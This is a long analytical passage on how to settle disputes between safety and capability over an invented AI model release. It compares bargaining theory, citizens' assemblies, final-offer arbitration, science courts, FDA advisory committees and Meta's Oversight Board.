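A board member torn between moral theories could imagine the theories bargaining inside her head. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, work this out using Nash's rule. They raise each theory's gain to the power of her credence in it before multiplying, so that theories she finds more likely count for more:

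(gain under theory 1)^p × (gain under theory 2)^(1 − p),

where p is her credence in the first theory. The rival approach, maximising expected choiceworthiness, multiplies each theory's valuation of an option by her credence and adds the results. Adding requires a common unit for the theories, and Nash's rule doesn't.

Suppose one theory values the three options as the product side does and the other values them as the safety side does, both with zero as the disagreement point. If she must pick one option, Nash's rule selects Restricted release when her credence in the first theory is between about 39% and 73%, Delay when it is lower, and Full release when it is higher.

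But moral theories don't actually negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possible zero points, including doing nothing, the result of random dictatorship, and the worst available option for each theory. The choice can greatly affect the result. If the zero point is each theory's worst option, Full release gives the second theory a gain of 0 and Delay gives the first theory a gain of 0, so both options have a product of 0. Restricted release then wins even if she is 99% sure of the first theory. If lotteries are allowed, the same zero point gives the same result as random dictatorship, with a 99% chance of Full release and a 1% chance of Delay.

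Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also show that the result of bargaining depends on whether an agent makes her decisions separately or together. In their example, Jenny has equal credence in two theories and faces two choices. The first is whether to kill one person or let two die. The second is whether to give a fixed sum to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people.

| Jenny's combined choice | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
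|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the two choices separately, under Nash's rule she should toss a fair coin for each, which is worth 0 on average under both theories. If she treats them as one choice, she should let two die and fund work on extinction risk, which is worth 9 under both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this dependence on grouping against the approach, since nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime at once and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. When people bargain with each other, though, grouping choices can be useful. A safety team that cares most about hacking and a product team that cares most about the release date can each give way on the other's main concern, but only if they negotiate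 both together.

In another of their examples, a donor can't decide between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. Many such donors want to split the money. Under the example's assumptions, Nash's rule supports splitting it, but ranks this no higher than a lottery in which one cause gets everything, with the odds set by the donor's credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the lottery. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores a variant in which each theory receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in it, and can then trade with the others. This suits resources that can be divided, such as a charity budget or a developer's staff and computing power, better than a yes-or-no decision about a release.

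Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The version they mainly compare it with creates a common unit by rescaling the theories, for example so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size under each. This rescaling is stipulated, so a board member who doubts that the theories share any unit could reasonably ask why the gaps should be equal.

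## Assemblies of randomly selected citizens

When a company's product and safety sides negotiate a compromise, nobody represents the people whose computers the model might break into. A citizens' assembly puts the question to people outside the dispute, chosen by lot from the public.

### From the draw to the report

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly on AI that EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held in November 2025. Switzerland's statistical office drew 7,000 addresses at random from the French-speaking regions, and the organisers sent each one a questionnaire and an invitation to spend four days at the assembly. Only 734 people answered, and 177 of them were willing and free to attend. The organisers then drew 40 members from these volunteers using a form of stratified random selection, adjusting each volunteer's chance so that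 the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics. Graduates made up 49% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the final group.

Balancing the group by age and education corrects only for traits the organisers measured. Nine in ten of the people they wrote to never answered, and the organisers think the technical subject put some of them off. If those people are more frightened of AI than the rest, or more bored by it, the balanced group will still underrepresent their views.

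A small random group can also misrepresent the public by chance. Suppose 55% of the public would choose Restricted release over Full release. A random group of 40 would still contain a majority for Full release about one time in five, and a random group of 500 about one time in a hundred. But it is much easier to bring 40 people together for four days than 500. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools could make larger groups practical by sorting the views of tens of thousands of people into themes. That would help organisers read the answers, but it wouldn't make participants listen to one another. A huge group of volunteers may also be less representative than a small random one.

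The members next hear evidence, ideally from experts who disagree. At EPFL, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the university's AI centre, gave the introductory lecture and spoke again on the second day. Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ and two members of parliament also spoke. The assembly later asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. On average, members said they left with a more favourable view of AI.

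None of this proves bias. In the survey beforehand, people trusted universities more than anyone else to develop AI responsibly, so the members might have wanted to fund them anyway. They also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because people can't easily notice when an argument has been left out.

Whoever writes the briefing can steer an assembly without saying anything false. In the invented case, the writer could report that Full release fails in only 0.2% of runs, or that it fails ten times as often as the older model. The usual remedy is to have outsiders check the materials. *People Shaping AI* reports that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had academics and non-profit groups vet the briefing for balance and accuracy for a forum on AI agents (systems that plan and act on a user's behalf). For a release dispute, it would probably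 be better to let each side write its own case and answer the other's. Somebody would still have to decide which sides to include. If the briefing has only a case for release and a case for delay, the members may never hear the critic's worry that partial safeguards give customers false comfort.

The members then talk, usually in small groups with a facilitator who keeps a few people from dominating. At EPFL, the members settled on five issues, drafted proposals on each, and voted where they had more proposals than they could keep.

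Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, describes a stricter rule from an online deliberation with 44 tables of ten people. A table could forward only ideas that everyone at it could live with, which gave each member a veto and screened out the most drastic proposals. Suppose nine people in ten could live with Restricted release and nobody changes their mind. Only about 35% of random tables of ten would have no objector, so about 15 of the 44 would forward the option. That might still be more tables than would forward Full release or Delay. But if every table had one objector to each option, no option would get through, and customers would keep the older model by default.

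The sponsor decides what happens to the report. EPFL promised to publicise the proposals and look for ways to bring them into later debates, which commits nobody to adopting them. A sponsor can promise more, for example to answer each recommendation in writing, hold a referendum, or do what the assembly recommends. It needs to make the promise before the members meet, because a developer that waits for the result can call the assembly binding if the members pick Full release and advisory if they pick Delay.

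### Discussion and voting cycles

An assembly voting on three options can produce the same voting cycle as any other group. Discussion might help if it makes preferences single-peaked, so that everyone judges the options along one line.

Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using data from deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample answers a questionnaire, reads a briefing, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again, without having to agree on a report. For each poll, List and his colleagues looked for the line that fitted the largest share of the participants' rankings. That share tended to rise after deliberation, and rose more on issues with a low public profile and among people who seemed to have deliberated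 more effectively. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase.

This is good evidence that discussion can make cycles less likely, though even 2 critics among 100 voters can keep one going. It is also hard to tell whether people have found a dimension that underlies the dispute or have picked up the only one in the briefing. The effect is weaker on prominent issues, which is a reason for caution because AI is one by 2026, although release policy may still be new to most of the public.

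People can also move closer together without their preferences becoming more single-peaked. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that gaps between chatbot users and non-users had generally narrowed after a deliberative poll on AI chatbots, with both groups moving towards each other. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) examine whether deliberation reshuffles who agrees with whom or moves everyone in parallel. Parallel movement leaves the disagreement as wide as before, but it can change the decision. If three members start with exchange rates of 1, 2 and 3 and each becomes more cautious, raising their rate by 1, the median rises from 2 to 3 and the group switches from Restricted release to Delay.

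### Two results from November 2025

The 40 members at EPFL could propose anything about AI. They approved 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, a task force against cybercrime, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. This limit directly concerns safety and capability, but the members didn't say how much useful work they would give up for it. Most of the 20 proposals are similarly general aims.

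A group can endorse general aims without discovering that they conflict. In EPFL's survey before the assembly, 70% of respondents wanted the authorities to regulate AI strictly, and 56% expected AI to improve healthcare significantly. A person can comfortably hold both views until asked how long a medical tool should wait for a safety check.

The Stanford forum on AI agents, a deliberative poll of 503 people in the United States and India, came closer to posing a trade-off. Its partners were Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. The Collective Intelligence Project was one of the groups that vetted the briefing, and its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes the matter as a choice between competing values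 such as convenience, speed, privacy and oversight.

Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. In discussion they were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as the agent asking for approval before completing an action. Stopping to ask makes the agent slower, but this is a small sacrifice. The lab's announcement reports the direction of people's views but not how large the majorities were or how far opinions moved. The developer in the invented case could know that people want an approval step without knowing whether they would accept 15 percentage points less work for 12 fewer failures.

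Properly measuring how deliberation changes opinions also requires comparing participants with people who did not deliberate, since the news can change minds too. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that, for an October 2025 deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, the lab compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups of 273 and 67. The law covers algorithms that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a home, so the participants discussed specific legal duties for the companies that build and use them.

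Lay people made a harder choice in 1976, when Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Harvard could build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one species into another. The mayor feared a plague, and prominent scientists argued publicly on both sides. The city set up a board of residents, apparently not chosen by lottery, that included a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead with safeguards much like those scientists had already recommended, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026). Observer also credits the rules with attracting the city's biotechnology industry. That may be partly true, but Harvard and its scientists would have been an attraction anyway. The case is better evidence that lay people can reach a usable decision on a technical question when someone is waiting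 for the answer.

### Frazier's council of 100

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Tech Policy Press, June 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed a standing council of 100 people, representative of the United States. Members would train for three months and then serve for two years. The council would choose three AI constitutions from a pool that includes some drafted by AI laboratories. These documents set out the values and rules a developer trains a model to follow. The council's choice would bind companies only through federal contracts, so a developer that disliked it could still sell to other customers.

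Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, justify the focus on contracts by arguing that the public deserves a say over the values of the AI systems that governments buy. Their examples include the Los Angeles Superior Court, where an AI company helps with legal research and drafting.

A constitution can settle trade-offs between safety and capability, for instance by setting how readily a model refuses questions about toxins. But choosing between finished documents is a blunt way to do this, because a member who prefers one constitution on biology and another on hacking can't combine them. Choosing three also leaves part of the dispute open. If one were permissive and another cautious, the council would have set something like an admissible range, and whoever picked from the three would decide the rest.

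The training has the same problem as the briefing. Experts in government and industry would compile the materials, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would probably play a central part in vetting them. Laboratories could then supply some of the constitutions and also help teach the people judging them. Frazier's plan would be stronger if critics of the laboratories wrote part of the course.

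AI can also change a lot in three months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and greatly loosened its biology filters in August. Assembly members who began their training on release day might still have been studying when the filters changed. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* (2026) offers a sensible division of labour. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, where slow deliberation is an advantage. This doesn't normally require them to diagnose an urgent technical incident. In the invented case, an assembly could set w once a year, say at 2, and the developer could apply that rate to each new model on the day the test results came in.

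A fixed rate would need revising whenever the kind of failure changed. An assembly that chose a rate of 2 with wiped records in mind might want a much higher one for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A standing council like Frazier's could revise the rate sooner than an assembly that has to start by sending 7,000 letters.

### Landemore's global assembly

In August 2026, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, proposed a global consultation in three stages on what AI is for. Within months, AI models would question a large part of the world's population and draft a statement of what people want from the technology. Smaller numbers of people would then discuss the draft online. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly convened by the United Nations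 could approve, amend or replace the earlier results. The final text would have about the same force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments that flout it suffer some damage to their reputations.

The stages are her answer to the objection that the process is slow, because a usable draft would exist even if time ran out. But the fastest stage is the least trustworthy. She grants that AI models are not neutral summarisers, and cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that many have more extreme values than the average person in international surveys. A model that summarises millions of answers has much the same power as someone who writes a briefing. The human discussions in the later stages are supposed to correct its mistakes.

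In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang argue that a citizens' assembly could slow the race to build more powerful AI if it represented humanity's diversity and was independent of the laboratories and national governments. Neither the laboratories nor the governments in Washington and Beijing want to slow down first, because each fears the others will carry on.

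They liken this to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but cooperates only if they trust the rest. Suppose two laboratories each gain 4 if both slow down. A laboratory that races gains 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gains 0. Slowing down is then the better choice for a laboratory only if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to slow down too. The laboratories need assurance rather than force. According to Landemore and Tang, this takes a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness whom every party finds credible. Evaluators engaged by the laboratories could do some of the checking, but if they judge a company against its own risk thresholds, a rival government has little reason to be reassured. The assembly's authority would therefore rest on trust in it rather than on power to compel.

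The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing against a slow rival were worth 5 instead of 3, each laboratory would do better by racing, whatever the other did, and no witness could change that. Landemore and Tang think nobody involved really prefers a temporary lead to a shared slowdown. That is plausible for people who expect a race to end in disaster, but less so for a government that thinks its own lead keeps the world safe.

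Choosing members whom both sides trust would also be difficult. If seats were proportional to population, an assembly of 100 would have about 18 people from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. The US government might well reject that. Giving China and the United States equal numbers might reassure them, but the assembly would then be less representative of the world's population. Members from countries that punish dissent might also struggle to act independently of their governments.

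Some of the evidence would have to stay secret. A full account of how testers got past a model's filters would help attackers, and rivals would pay well for a laboratory's training methods. But the members don't need to see everything. To choose between Full release and Restricted release, they need to know how many tasks each completes, how often each fails and what a failure does to its victim. Evaluators with inside access could certify this without explaining how an attack works. This would be better than having governments vet members before showing them secret material, because a government that can reject members can shape the assembly. Since the members would be relying on the evaluators, they ought to have a say in who appoints the evaluators.

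### People outside the draw

Voters don't elect an assembly's members and can't remove them. In her book *Politics Without Politicians*, Landemore proposes replacing elected politicians altogether, and The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* objects that her plan to save democracy would make it undemocratic. For AI, the objection is that 40 or 100 strangers would decide how much risk everyone else must bear.

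*Reimagining Democracy for AI* gives the standard reply that an assembly gets its democratic legitimacy from resembling the population, which it does far better than most elected bodies. Good organisers also show the wider public how people like them reached their conclusions. This is some reason to prefer an assembly to a company board, which neither resembles the public nor answers to it. But resembling people doesn't give an assembly their permission to decide for them. For example, a nurse who wasn't selected may disagree about AI with a nurse who was.

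Deliberation also weakens the members' resemblance to the public. The members at EPFL became more favourable to AI over four days, so by the end they probably no longer held the views of the people they were drawn to represent. Supporters can say that the members now show what the public would think if it had the same information and time. That is a good reason to listen to the members, but a less convincing reason to let them bind people who had neither the information nor the time.

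Landemore replies in her August essay that many constitutions we now accept began with worse exclusions, such as shutting out all women, and that later generations built on them and corrected the exclusions. The comparison shows that a flawed start can be worth having, but not that the people shut out were obliged to obey the result at the time. Her suggestion of referendums answers the objection more directly, because everyone could vote on what the assembly proposed. A parliament could also adopt an assembly's exchange rate as law and be accountable to voters for it.

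These remedies depend on a sponsor willing to act, and an assembly has little leverage over one that isn't. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises people who want to democratise AI for settling on deliberation and random selection, and proposes a view of politics based on "contentious publics" instead. The criticism seems fair on this point. Once 40 randomly selected people have gone home, they can do little about a developer that shelves their report. A trade union or a patients' group that lost the same argument would still have its members, its funds and a reason to try again.

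## Appointed arbiters

A developer can shelve an assembly's report because the assembly disbands after writing it. Parties who want a binding decision can instead appoint an arbiter and agree in advance to follow the arbiter's ruling. The arbiter might be a judge, a labour arbitrator, a panel of scientists or a board that a company creates and gives the power to overrule it.

Arbiters do two jobs that are easy to confuse. Sometimes they find the better answer, as when a tester works out how often Full release fails. At other times, reasoning can't settle which of several answers is best, so they choose one, as when someone sets w at 2 because the developer needs a number. The first job takes knowledge, but someone who knew nothing about AI could do the second by tossing a coin, provided the parties accepted the result.

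### When there is reason to defer

Joseph Raz, who thought reason could permit either of two incomparable options, also wrote an influential account of authority. Grant (2014), in *Judging Without Scales*, sets out its three main claims:

- An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them.
- The normal way to show that someone has authority over other people is to show that they would follow those reasons better by obeying than by judging for themselves.
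- A directive replaces some of those reasons, so people should not count it as one more reason alongside them.

Raz adds that, for the question at hand, getting the answer right must be more important than deciding for oneself. Parents sometimes let a child choose badly because the child needs the practice.

This account works well for failure rates. Suppose a product manager guesses that Restricted release fails 3 times in 10,000 runs, and an independent laboratory reports 8 after long testing. The manager will usually do better to use the laboratory's figure. If the laboratory has already considered the evidence behind her guess, she shouldn't average the two numbers, because that would count her evidence twice.

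She doesn't need to understand the laboratory's methods. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Raz's account requires only that people can assess an authority's track record. If about 8 failures per 10,000 runs turn up after the release, the laboratory has earned some trust. But no event after a release could show that 2 was a better exchange rate than 3, so an arbiter who sets that rate, w, can't earn trust this way.

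When experts know the facts but not how to weigh safety against capability, their knowledge gives the parties good reason to accept their figures but not their recommendation. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge automatically brings a right to rule.

Some people may also be experts on how to weigh safety against capability. Grant allows that moral expertise may exist, since some people have more time than others to think a question through, but he expects it to matter only rarely. It would matter only if we were unsure ourselves, believed that the experts were better placed to judge, and found that they agreed with one another. People who have spent years on AI safety disagree sharply about how much capability to give up for it, so the last condition fails.

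A better reason to defer on weights is that the developer can choose only one option. If both sides would rather have either Full release or Restricted release than keep arguing, each has a reason to accept an arbiter's choice, even if the arbiter knows no more than they do. Raz also thought that public officials should follow existing legal rules when the underlying reasons run out. Otherwise they would decide by personal taste, which they can't justify to the public.

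Grant doubts that this always settles the matter. The need for a decision adds a reason in favour of whatever the arbiter chose, but that reason may not be enough to make the choice better than the alternative, just as one extra point of capability did not make Restricted release better than Full release in the small-improvement argument. Suppose the arbiter chooses Full release. A safety engineer has a reason to go along with it, because the developer needs a decision, and a reason to keep objecting, because strangers will suffer more failures. Raz held that a legitimate directive always defeats the reasons it excludes. Grant thinks both of the engineer's reasons can survive. That seems right, at least if she never promised to accept the result, and the stranger whose computer the model might break into certainly made no such promise.

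### The line and the rock

Judges often have to weigh interests that have no common measure. In *Bendix Autolite v. Midwesco* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered an Ohio law that gave people extra time to sue companies from other states unless those companies had appointed an agent in Ohio to receive lawsuits. The Court weighed the burden on interstate trade against Ohio's interest in helping its residents sue, and struck the law down. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but objected to the weighing, which he compared to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". He wanted judges to leave such decisions to Congress.

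The Court returned to this remark in 2023, when pork producers challenged a California law on the welfare of pigs. Justice Neil Gorsuch endorsed Scalia's objection, but only two of the other eight justices fully agreed with him on that point (Dorf, 2023, *Against Incommensurability in the Prop 12 Case and Beyond*).

Dorf used to like the comparison but now finds it less convincing. He argues that a line from the Earth to the Sun is surely longer than a pebble is heavy, and that people choose between a tasty doughnut and a healthy salad without converting pleasure and health into one unit. He is right that judges can compare things without a common measure, but his line and pebble are an easy case, like Full release and the absurd option with 5,000 failures, and don't help a judge compare a line of ordinary length with a rock of ordinary weight.

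Dorf suspects the real complaint is about discretion, and he replies that judges who prefer strict rules exercise just as much. He says the evidence supports him, but he cites none in the essay. Even if he is right about the methods judges use now, a fixed exchange rate between safety and capability would leave them less discretion than an instruction to weigh the two.

### The last step of the proportionality test

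Courts in many countries weigh interests as the last step of a proportionality test, which they use to decide whether a government may restrict a right. Suppose a regulator orders Delay, and a customer complains that the order restricts her freedom to do her work. The court would ask four questions.

1. Does the order have a legitimate aim? Preventing severe failures is one.
2. Does the order serve that aim? It does, because Delay has 2 failures per 10,000 runs and Full release has 20.
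3. Would a less restrictive order serve the aim equally well? Restricted release would let the customer do more work, but with 8 failures it would not prevent as many.
4. Is the benefit worth the restriction? Compared with Restricted release, Delay avoids 6 more failures and gives up 15 percentage points of completed tasks.

The third question works like the dominance test. A court would strike down an order that imposed Weak restriction, because Restricted release lets customers do more and prevents more failures. But the fourth question depends on w, because Delay is justified only if one avoided failure is worth at least 2.5 points. In *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Rational Legal Decision-Making*, Veel describes this as the difficulty of saying what it means for one value to outweigh another.

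One reply is to compare how fully an option satisfies each value. Chapman (2013), in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Defeasibility*, argues that courts can do this without a common measure. In the invented case, tasks completed range from 50% to 80%, so Restricted release, at 65%, achieves half of the possible gain in capability. Failures range from 20 down to 2, so Restricted release, with 8, achieves two thirds of the possible gain in safety. A court might choose it because it does reasonably well on both.

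However, if the court treats equal shares of the two ranges as equally valuable, it has set w at 30 ÷ 18, or about 1.67. This rate also depends on the list of options. If the list included the absurd option with 5,000 failures, Full release and Restricted release would both provide more than 99% of the available safety, and Full release would come out ahead. Chapman acknowledges that a problem of "public significance" remains. Presumably two thirds of the available safety could be a great public benefit or a trivial one, and we can't tell which from the fraction.

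Ríos Carrillo, in *Proportionality, Comparability and Parity*, also argues that the test can survive these objections. Grant would keep it too, provided that courts admit its limits. He thinks incommensurable values leave a range of reasonable decisions, which suggests that a court could uphold any order within that range and leave the choice to the regulator. The court would uphold Delay if the admissible range for w ran from 1 to 3, but would strike it down if the range stopped at 2. The judges would no longer need an exact rate but would still have to decide where reasonable disagreement ends.

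The legal scholar Francisco Urbina wants courts to abandon proportionality. *The Rule of Law Sold Short*, a review of his book, explains that he favors narrow rights that a government may never limit. One such right might forbid any release with more than 10 failures per 10,000 runs. Judges could apply it without weighing anything, but whoever chose 10 rather than 5 would already have traded safety against capability. Mathews (2021), who has co-written a book on proportionality, finds Urbina's case against it unconvincing.

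The European Court of Human Rights preferred a fixed rule in *Evans v United Kingdom*, which Grant discusses. Natallie Evans and her partner had created embryos for fertility treatment before surgeons removed her ovaries. The couple separated, and he withdrew his consent to the use of the embryos, which British law let either of them do until implantation. An English judge had called the couple's interests "entirely incommensurable" and said that any decision would be practically impossible to justify. The European court upheld the law partly because a fixed rule avoided the arbitrariness of weighing those interests case by case.

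Grant asks why this reasoning wouldn't replace balancing in every similar case. The reasoning is also incomplete. Predictability is a reason to have a rule, but a law that made consent final once the embryos existed would have been just as predictable, so a court or parliament needs some other reason to choose between the two.

### Arbitrators who split the difference

In conventional arbitration, the arbiter can impose any terms. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a proposal and the arbiter must choose one of them unchanged. American baseball uses this method to set some players' salaries.

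Suppose the product side and the safety side ask an arbiter to set the rate w. If the arbiter averages their proposals, proposals of 1 and 3 produce a rate of 2 and therefore Restricted release. The safety side could ask for 5 instead of 3, which would raise the rate to 3 and result in Delay. The product side has a similar reason to propose less than it wants, and neither side has much reason to make concessions beforehand.

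Carl Stevens made this criticism in *Is Compulsory Arbitration Compatible with Bargaining?* (1966) and suggested the final-offer method as a remedy. An arbiter who privately favours 2 and must choose between 1 and 5 would pick the product side's 1 because it is closer, so the safety side's exaggeration would lead to Full release. Stevens hoped that the fear of losing outright would make both sides moderate their offers and lead most disputes to settle.

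Henry Farber showed in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (1980) that the two sides' proposals need not converge. A more extreme proposal is less likely to win but worth more if it does. Suppose both sides think the arbiter's preferred rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3. One side wants w as low as possible, the other as high as possible, and neither minds risk. Each does best by proposing its own end of the range. The arbiter must then choose between 1 and 3, which means Full release or Delay, and can't select Restricted release even if 2 seems right.

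If both sides knew that the arbiter's preferred rate was between 1.6 and 2.4, one would propose 1.6 and the other 2.4, and either proposal would lead to Restricted release. Final-offer arbitration therefore works best when the arbiter is predictable, but there are few past decisions on new AI systems to base predictions on.

In Farber's model, a side that fears losing makes a more moderate proposal and wins more often. *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom, 1984) examines police pay disputes in New Jersey, where unions won about two thirds of the final-offer cases. More modest proposals from the unions are a likelier explanation than bias, because arbitrators seemed to apply similar standards in conventional cases. A developer that loses most of its cases before an arbiter may likewise be asking for too much.

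It is hard to tell whether arbitrators split the difference. Farber pointed out in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration* (1981) that if both sides expect a rate of about 2, they may propose 1 and 3. An arbiter who ignores both proposals and chooses 2 will then appear to have split the difference. Farber and Max Bazerman tried to separate the two explanations in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (1986) by giving professional arbitrators hypothetical pay disputes with varying facts and offers. The facts and the offers both influenced the awards, and the arbitrators relied more on the facts when the offers were far apart. A party may therefore gain by exaggerating its offer, but with diminishing returns.

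The evidence gives less support to Stevens's hope that more parties would settle. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1992), Ashenfelter, Janet Currie, Farber and Matthew Spiegel found that pairs of bargainers in a laboratory failed to agree at least as often under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration. Laboratory bargaining over money differs greatly from a dispute about an AI release, but the result is a reason not to adopt the final-offer method just to encourage agreement.

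Pay disputes are also easier in one respect, because an arbitrator can check what police officers earn in the next town. An arbiter choosing w would have no comparable figure to check and would probably give the parties' proposals more weight, which would make exaggeration more tempting.

### Experts who rule only on facts

An arbiter can avoid setting w by ruling only on the facts. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz suggested this kind of arbiter in *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment* (1967), and his idea became known as the science court. Scientists on each side of a dispute would present their evidence and cross-examine one another. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the outcome. They would publish their view of the facts, and elected officials would decide what to do.

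A US government task force proposed an experiment with a science court in 1976, but the court never became an established institution. In the late 1970s, Minnesota's governor offered one to farmers and utilities fighting over a power line, but it never took place.

In the invented case, a science court could rule on how often Full release fails. Even that ruling might involve a judgment about weights, because 20 failures in a single batch of tests are consistent with a range of true failure rates, and the best option can change within that range. If the judges reported only one figure, how cautious they were would influence the decision. They could largely avoid this by publishing the whole range and by counting wiped records and break-ins separately, so that officials could decide how bad each was.

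Andrew Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom, wants a similar division for AI. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president can remove the heads of independent federal agencies at will. Freedman concludes in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* that nobody can insulate political decisions from politics, but that the facts can be protected. He proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and competing private testers measure the risks, and that the government decide how to respond.

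Competition might make it harder for one administration to distort every result. But the centre's leaders answer to the commerce secretary, and testers who lost their accreditation could no longer do the work. A president who disliked the results could therefore put pressure on the testers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates facts from weights less sharply. Its advisory committees of outside experts examine evidence in public and often vote on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the agency makes the final decision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the FDA's accountability for medical devices that use AI as "strong", partly because of these committees.

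The agency usually agrees with its committees. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross reported in the *Milbank Quarterly* in 2019 that it had disagreed with 22% of their recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and that it was more restrictive than the committee in about three quarters of those cases. Matthew Daval and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2023 that it had agreed with 88% of committee votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees voted for, but withheld approval from only 67% of those they voted against.

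These studies seem to conflict on whether the agency is more cautious than its advisers. They cover different kinds of decision, and timing can also matter, because the agency may refuse a drug at first and approve it later. High rates of agreement do not show how much influence the committees have, since two groups of experts who read the same evidence would often agree anyway.

The FDA can get around a committee's vote, as it did with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In November 2020, ten committee members voted against treating one trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, none voted for it and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 because it reduced plaques in the brain, a basis the committee had not voted on, and three members resigned. An AI developer could get around a panel in a similar way by asking it whether a model is safe for research and then releasing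 the model to everyone.

### What Meta's Oversight Board offers AI companies

Facebook faced a crisis of trust in 2018. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues recall in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* that the company alone decided what billions of people could post, though people did not trust it to protect their rights. Facebook, now called Meta, responded by creating an Oversight Board. The Board's rulings on whether to remove or restore a post bind Meta, but its broader recommendations do not.

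Two members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), think AI companies should create something similar. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* calls for overseers from many parts of the world who control their own membership and can bind the company. The company could not take back their funding, and nobody could remove them early without good cause. They would publish their decisions with reasons and apply standards that the company couldn't change for convenience, such as international human rights law.

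The demand for outside standards has some merit. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. An arbiter who enforced only the company's own policy could no longer have held it to that commitment. Suzanne Nossel, another Board member, makes a related complaint in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, which calls the document that guides Anthropic's model Claude a constitution "about vibes, not rights".

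Human rights law would not provide a rate for trading safety against capability, though. The Board already uses a version of the proportionality test when free expression in a post conflicts with someone's safety. An AI board that did the same would still have to answer the fourth question.

Yoshino and Lemos report that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. This is a respectable record, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many adoptions were partial or would have happened anyway. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* criticises the Board for providing no meaningful measures of its impact and for consistently avoiding the hardest questions.

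The Board's 2021 ruling on Donald Trump illustrates the second criticism. The Board upheld Facebook's suspension of his account, but objected that the suspension had no fixed length and told the company to choose a penalty. People who appoint an arbiter to decide a question don't want to have to decide it themselves. The ruling can still be defended as restraint, on the grounds that a company should write its own rules before anyone enforces them.

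Meta also kept control of its general policies. In January 2025 it loosened its rules on hateful speech and said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The Board could only complain afterwards that the company had acted hastily.

A board might suit AI releases better than posts because a developer releases only a few major models a year, so the board could examine every one. It can review only a tiny fraction of posts, and Lawfare asks whether such a selective institution could oversee AI at scale. But restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a model could cost a developer a lot of revenue. Meta's willingness to obey the Board on posts is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would obey a board on releases.

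### Selection, money and consistency

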